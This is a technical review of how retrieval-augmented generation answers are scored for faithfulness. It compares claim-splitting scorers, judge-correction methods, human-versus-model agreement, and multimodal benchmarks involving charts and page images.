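An auditor sees only the question, the answer and the cited sources, and sometimes a list of retrieved documents. When Gemini cited a video that didn't support a claim, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello couldn't tell whether the search had returned an irrelevant video or the model had misused a relevant one. They also didn't know whether the model had processed the pictures, the sound or only a transcript. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that some AI search engines answer without searching the web. A vendor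 can also change the model or the retriever at any time, and Magesh and colleagues noticed answers changing during their study, particularly in Lexis+ AI.

Vendors could answer several of these questions from their own records, which show what customers ask, which passages reach the model, and whether the system adds citations before or after writing the answer. They could also run the test with the altered deadline, since they control the index.

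Vendors may know how often customers open the cited sources, while outsiders mostly learn about the failures that reach a court. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which someone admitted filing legal arguments from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. It also cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The list includes errors from general chatbots as well as legal tools, and it omits false citations that nobody caught.

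## Automatic scoring of answers, from passages to pages and images

The legal audit graded every answer by hand, which takes too long for most evaluations. The video audit used three model judges, and the strictest found about three times as many unsupported claims as the others. Most results for multimodal RAG depend on such automatic scorers, so a difference between text and image scores could come from the scorer as well as the system.

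### Splitting an answer into claims

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, described a method that researchers still use for text. A language model splits an answer into short statements. It then takes each statement, decides whether the retrieved text supports it, and gives a brief reason before its verdict. If $S$ is the set of statements and $V$ the set of supported ones, the faithfulness score is

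$$F=\frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

Suppose the retriever returns the sentence "The European operating margin was 14% in 2024 and 11% in 2025." The system answers that the margin fell by three percentage points, from 14% to 11%, because energy prices rose.

| Claim | Does the sentence support it? |
|---|---|
| The margin was 14% in 2024 | Yes |
| The margin was 11% in 2025 | Yes |
| It fell by three percentage points | Yes, by subtraction |
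| Rising energy prices caused the fall | No |

The score is 3/4, or 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if energy prices really were the cause, because the method measures faithfulness, not factuality. The score also depends on how the model splits the answer into statements. If it had put both years' margins into one statement, the same answer would have scored 2/3.

Es and colleagues tested the method on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, people and the scorer chose the more faithful of two answers, and they made the same choice 95% of the time. When ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10 instead, it matched people 72% of the time. But the comparisons were easy, because ChatGPT had written one answer with access to the page and the other without it, and the questions were about events more recent than its training data.

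Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, took another approach. They trained small judge models to label a whole answer as faithful or not, so an answer with one unsupported claim out of four can't receive partial credit. Their more useful idea was to correct the judge's average with at least 150 human labels. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j-f(x_j)\bigr)$$

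The first term is the judge's average label $f$ over $N$ answers that nobody has checked. The second is the average of the human label $y$ minus the judge's label over $n$ answers that people have checked. If the judge's labels average ten points too high on the checked answers, the second term lowers the estimate by ten points.

This can give an accurate average even when the judge is often wrong. On a set of conversations about Wikipedia topics, the judge scored only 62.5% of the answers correctly, but ARES estimated that 47.8% were faithful when the true figure was 45.8%. An operator could use that estimate to track a system's quality, but not to decide which answers to show a customer.

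The judges also failed when Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested them on material far from their training data. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.33 in other languages and 0.28 on computer code, where 1 means the judge put systems in exactly the right order and about 0 means the order was random. The researchers didn't test the judges on images.

### How often model judges agree with people

The largest comparison on text comes from a 2024 competition at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), people and GPT-4o judged whether cited passages supported the sentences that cited them. The table shows both sets of verdicts on the same 6,742 cases, which people judged without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

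| Verdict | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

GPT-4o and human judges gave the same verdict in 56% of cases. GPT-4o gave a verdict of "no support" about half as often as people did. With half credit for partial support, the average score was 0.53 from people and 0.64 from GPT-4o. But the two ranked the systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79, because a judge that gives every system higher scores can still rank them in the right order.

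On another set of topics, people saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, and their agreement with it rose to 72%, though some may simply have accepted the label. But when an independent person re-examined 537 cases, that person agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human judge.

High agreement can also hide a useless judge. Suppose an answer set has 100 claims, a person rejects five of them, and the judge rejects five different ones. They agree on 90 claims, yet the judge has missed every error the person found. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

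$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.905}{1-0.905}\approx-0.05$$

*ragR* (2026) tested a scorer of the Ragas type in three experiments. The scorer and the annotators agreed on 90% to 93% of faithfulness labels, but they seldom rejected the same statements. As a result, kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.26, −0.01 and 0.30.

A newer model judged whole answers fairly well. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts and GPT-5.1 scored 50 answers for faithfulness. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with each other and above 0.77 with the model's. The model again scored slightly higher, averaging 0.76 against the experts' 0.75 and 0.70. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from only 50 answers, all from text benchmarks.

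Human annotators also need clear instructions. In an early round of annotation for *MEMERAG* (2025), a multilingual test of RAG judges, agreement between annotators, also corrected for chance, was only 0.45. Better guidelines raised it to 0.81. Low agreement between a model and a person may therefore reflect a vague definition of support more than a bad model.

### The same four claims with a chart

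The evidence for the European margins could be the bar chart on page 47 instead of a sentence. The answer and its four claims would stay the same, but the score would depend on what the checker receives and how well it reads that input.

| What the checker uses | Claims it accepts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The page image, read correctly | 14%, 11%, three-point fall | 0.75 |
| The page image, with the 2025 bar misread as 12% | 14% | 0.25 |
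| A description that says only that European margins declined | None | 0 |
| OCR of the title, years, legend and axis marks | None | 0 |
| A tight crop of the two bars, without the axis | None | 0 |

In the last three rows, the checker reasons correctly from its evidence, but the bar heights or the scale had been removed before the check began. Zhang (2026), in *Roles of MLLMs in Visually Rich Document Retrieval for RAG*, calls Ragas and ARES only initial measures for multimodal systems, since new errors arise when a system links a claim to the wrong part of an image.

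A checker can also be too generous because it misreads an image in the same way as the generator, a problem that rarely arises with text. If the generator misreads the 2025 bar as 12%, it will answer that the margin fell by two points, from 14% to 12%, because energy prices rose. Only the first claim now has support, but a checker built on the same vision-language model may make the same mistake, accept three claims and award 0.75.

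### RAG-Check

*RAG-Check* (Mortaheb, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2025) presents a scorer that uses the retrieved images directly. It gives each image a relevance score based on how well the image fits the question, and each statement in the answer a correctness score based on how well the statement fits all the retrieved images. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

They distinguish three sources of error. The retriever can select the wrong image, a vision-language model can describe the right image incorrectly, or the generator can misuse a correct description. The relevance score addresses the first error. The correctness score compares the final answer with the original images, so it can detect the other two but can't show which one occurred.

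Mortaheb and colleagues split 121,000 samples into 101,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Each sample has a photograph, a true statement about it and a false one. The photographs come from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. People had labeled some of the statements for an earlier study, and GPT-4o wrote others, which people then checked.

| Score | Overall accuracy | Good items accepted | Bad items rejected |
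|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 86.5% | 90.9% | 83.1% |
| Correctness | 87.5% | 94.0% | 80.6% |

The paper's summary rounds both figures to 88%. The base vision-language models, LLaVA and VILA, were right 72% and 73% of the time when prompted to do the same tasks, so the training helped a lot.

The correctness scorer still accepts about 19% of false statements. If a share $s$ of a system's statements is correct, the share it accepts will be about

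$$0.94s+0.194(1-s)$$

A system with 80% correct statements would score 79%, and one with 50% would score 57%, so a 30-point gap would shrink to 22 points. If the scorer's errors are independent, it would judge all four claims correctly in about two thirds of answers with three true claims and one false one.

Mortaheb and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgments on 1,000 questions with five retrieved photographs each. Their relevance score matched people's preferences between images better than CLIP's similarity score did (0.879 against 0.689, on a measure that gives more weight to pairs people rated far apart). The correctness score matched a person's verdict on 91% of statements. Mortaheb and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed, or how many false statements the scorer caught in this test.

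The scorer leaves out statements containing words such as "might," "many," "often" and "better," because it classifies them as subjective. This makes sense for opinions, but it also excludes some factual claims, such as "The margin was better in 2024," which could be checked against the chart. If the analyst's system had written that energy prices *might* have caused the fall, the scorer would skip that claim, and a perfect checker would give the answer 3/3 instead of 3/4.

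Another experiment shows how a scorer can be biased toward a system built around it. Average relevance scores ranged from 30% to 41% when CLIP chose the five images for each question, and from 71% to 89.5% when the relevance model chose them. A large gain was almost certain because the same model chose the images and graded them, though the human comparison suggests that some of the gain was real.

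These photographs include no charts or scanned pages. Telling whether a boy in a picture wears a hat requires different skills from reading an unlabeled bar in a chart, so we can't assume the 88% applies to the annual report.

### MRAG-Suite and its claim checker

*MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) does include charts and pages. It combines eight sources: photographs, web images, business charts, technical plots, slides, scanned documents, scholarly papers and questions that need fine visual detail. Ji removed questions that Claude 3.5 could answer without evidence, then the easiest of the rest, which left about 25,900. Three quarters come from one source, WebQA.

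The suite's checker, MM-RAGChecker, prompts existing models, so it needs no training data. It splits an answer into claims and compares each claim with up to three images and three text passages, one at a time. It labels each image or passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or doing neither. The claim counts as supported if any item supports it, as contradicted if none supports it and at least one contradicts it, and as a hallucination if no item does either.

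This avoids turning images into captions, but the rule for combining labels has two weaknesses. If a press release reports a five-point fall and the chart shows a three-point fall, a claim of five points counts as supported, and the score doesn't reflect the conflict. The rule can also reject a sound inference. If the 2024 margin is on one page and the 2025 margin is on another, neither page alone supports the claim that the margin fell by three points.

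Ji didn't compare the checker's judgments with people's. The paper's kappa of 0.74 measures how well two annotators agreed on whether questions were ambiguous. Ji also inspected 50 wrong answers. In 40% of them, the system had retrieved the right image but misread or ignored it, and in 30% it had failed to combine several pieces of evidence. The rest were simpler reasoning mistakes or failed searches. Most of the unsupported claims the checker found in longer answers were plausible details, such as the breed of a dog that really was catching a frisbee.

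The checker's published numbers don't fit its definitions. Since each claim gets one label, the shares of supported claims and hallucinations can't add up to more than 100%:

| Model and source | Supported | Hallucinated | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, charts (image evidence) | 54.9% | 57.3% | 112.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, photographs | 62.6% | 45.2% | 107.8% |
| Claude 3.5, fine visual detail | 39.5% | 85.1% | 124.6% |

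Another measure, "self-knowledge," is the share of supported claims that no retrieved item supports. Under the checker's rule this must be zero, but most published values are above zero. The code may use different definitions from the paper. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the error types from the 50 inspected answers are more informative than the checker's percentages.

### Ambiguous questions and missing labels

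Even a perfect judge gives misleading scores if the benchmark has bad questions or incomplete answer keys. Shen, Wang and colleagues, in *Are We on the Right Way to Assess Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, found four common problems in benchmarks for document systems:

- Many test only the retriever or only the generator, which hides how errors in one affect the other.
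- Many questions assume that the user already has the right page. "What is the title of the slide?" can't guide a search through thousands of slides.
- Researchers often write a question from one page and label only that page as evidence, although others may contain the same answer. A retriever that finds one of the others gets no credit.
- Some questions that supposedly need several steps are just two separate questions joined by "and."

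The benchmark Double-Bench has 5,168 questions about 3,276 documents (72,880 pages) in six languages. GPT-4o wrote each single-step question from part of a page. Two retrievers, one for text and one for page images, then looked for other pages that might answer the question, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B checked the candidates. If more than five pages contained the answer, the model added a distinguishing detail to the question and the process started again. For multi-step questions, a model followed links in a graph of facts so that each step depended on the one before. People reviewed the evidence labels and changed 8% of them.

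On this benchmark, the best page-image retriever, ColQwen2.5, barely beat the best text retriever, Qwen3-Embedding. They found the necessary evidence in their top five results for 79.5% and 77.6% of questions, respectively. Both did much worse on three-step questions, at 69.6% and 66.8%.

GPT-4o graded the final answers from 0 to 10 against a reference, and 7 or more counted as correct.

| System | Evidence in top five | Correct answers |
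|---|---|---|
| MDocAgent | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| ColQwen2.5 with GPT-4o | 79.5% | 60.4% |
| ViDoRAG | 68.2% | 53.6% |
| M3DocRAG | 60.8% | 45.1% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that retrieval is still the main bottleneck, though the system with the best retrieval didn't give the most correct answers. They also found that MDocAgent and ViDoRAG tried to answer nearly every question, even when the search had failed, while M3DocRAG usually declined. The accuracy scores give no credit for declining, so they may undervalue the more cautious system.

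The benchmark's construction may have favored one model. When given the right evidence, Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 87.4% of single-step questions correctly, compared with 67.8% for GPT-4o and 60.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen had selected which pages counted as evidence, so the benchmark may contain few pages that Qwen can't interpret. Shen and colleagues see Qwen's high score as a sign that the labels are good. Both explanations could be partly true, and the human review reduces the concern. GPT-4o wrote the questions and graded the answers but still scored lower than Qwen, so those roles don't guarantee the highest score.

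### The right page without the answer

Retrieval scores are too low when labels are missing and can be too high when results are matched by page. In *UniDoc-Bench*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared text and image retrieval on 1,600 questions about 70,000 PDF pages. Because text chunks and page images are different units, they traced each retrieved item back to its page numbers and counted a match if any of those pages contained reference evidence.

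In their example, the retriever returns pages 1 to 3, the reference evidence covers pages 3 to 5, and the answer is on page 5. Page 3 is in both ranges, so the retrieval counts as correct, but the generator never receives the answer.

The same rule can hide a failure within a single page. For the analyst's question, a chunk containing only the chart's footnote would count as a match because it comes from page 47. An image of the whole page would also count, but it would include the chart's bars. Page matching may therefore inflate scores for text retrieval more than for image retrieval, although it can inflate both when the evidence covers several pages. Peng and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the absolute scores.

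Their results also show why retrieval scores can't replace checking the answers. Completeness in the table is the share of necessary facts that a model judge finds in the answer. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers in all four systems.

| Retrieval method | Recall, top ten | Precision, top ten | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 79.0% | 27.3% | 61.9% |
| Page images | 82.1% | 16.6% | 52.7% |
| Shared embedding space (GME) | 85.5% | 43.1% | 63.9% |
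| Separate text and image searches | 86.4% | 43.0% | 65.4% |

Retrieving page images gave higher recall than retrieving text, but the answers were less complete. This was true even for questions whose answers appear only in an image. On those, image retrieval found the right page more often (87.8% against 72.4%), but its answers were less complete (48.6% against 61.6%). The text system had an advantage because it also passed the figures attached to each chunk to the generator. GPT-4.1 could therefore receive a chart on its own from the text system, but received the full page containing it from the image system.

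### When the scorer creates the gap

A text system and an image system can receive different scores even if their answers are equally good. Suppose the evidence supports 90% of each system's claims. The text checker accepts 97% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones. The image checker also accepts 20% of unsupported claims, but it misreads so many charts that it accepts only 80% of supported ones. The scores are

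$$0.97\times0.9+0.20\times0.1=0.893$$

$$0.80\times0.9+0.20\times0.1=0.740$$

The 15-point gap comes entirely from the checkers. These rates are invented, but the video audit found a real effect of this kind. About a quarter of the claims that a judge had rejected based on the transcript gained support once the judge could use the video itself.

This concern remains despite the good rankings at TREC. GPT-4o's lenient scoring mostly canceled out there because every system cited text passages and had the same judge. It may not cancel out when one system cites text and another cites charts. For example, in MRAG-Suite's results for charts, images support 54.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's claims and text supports 7.8%. Even aside from the problems with those figures, the difference could come from the model, the evidence available in each medium, or the checker.

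Researchers can tell these causes apart by having people label a few hundred claims for each medium and applying the ARES correction to each medium separately. In the invented example, people would find support for about 90% of the sampled chart claims, while the checker accepted 74%, so the correction would add about 16 points and close most of the gap.

Evaluators can also avoid asking the scorer to read images. To score completeness, Peng and colleagues' judge compared each written answer with a written reference that people had checked. The judge used the same references for both systems, so the nine-point lead of text over page images is unlikely to come from a checker misreading charts. But this method can't detect an unsupported addition, such as the claim about energy prices, so someone still has to compare the answer with the page.
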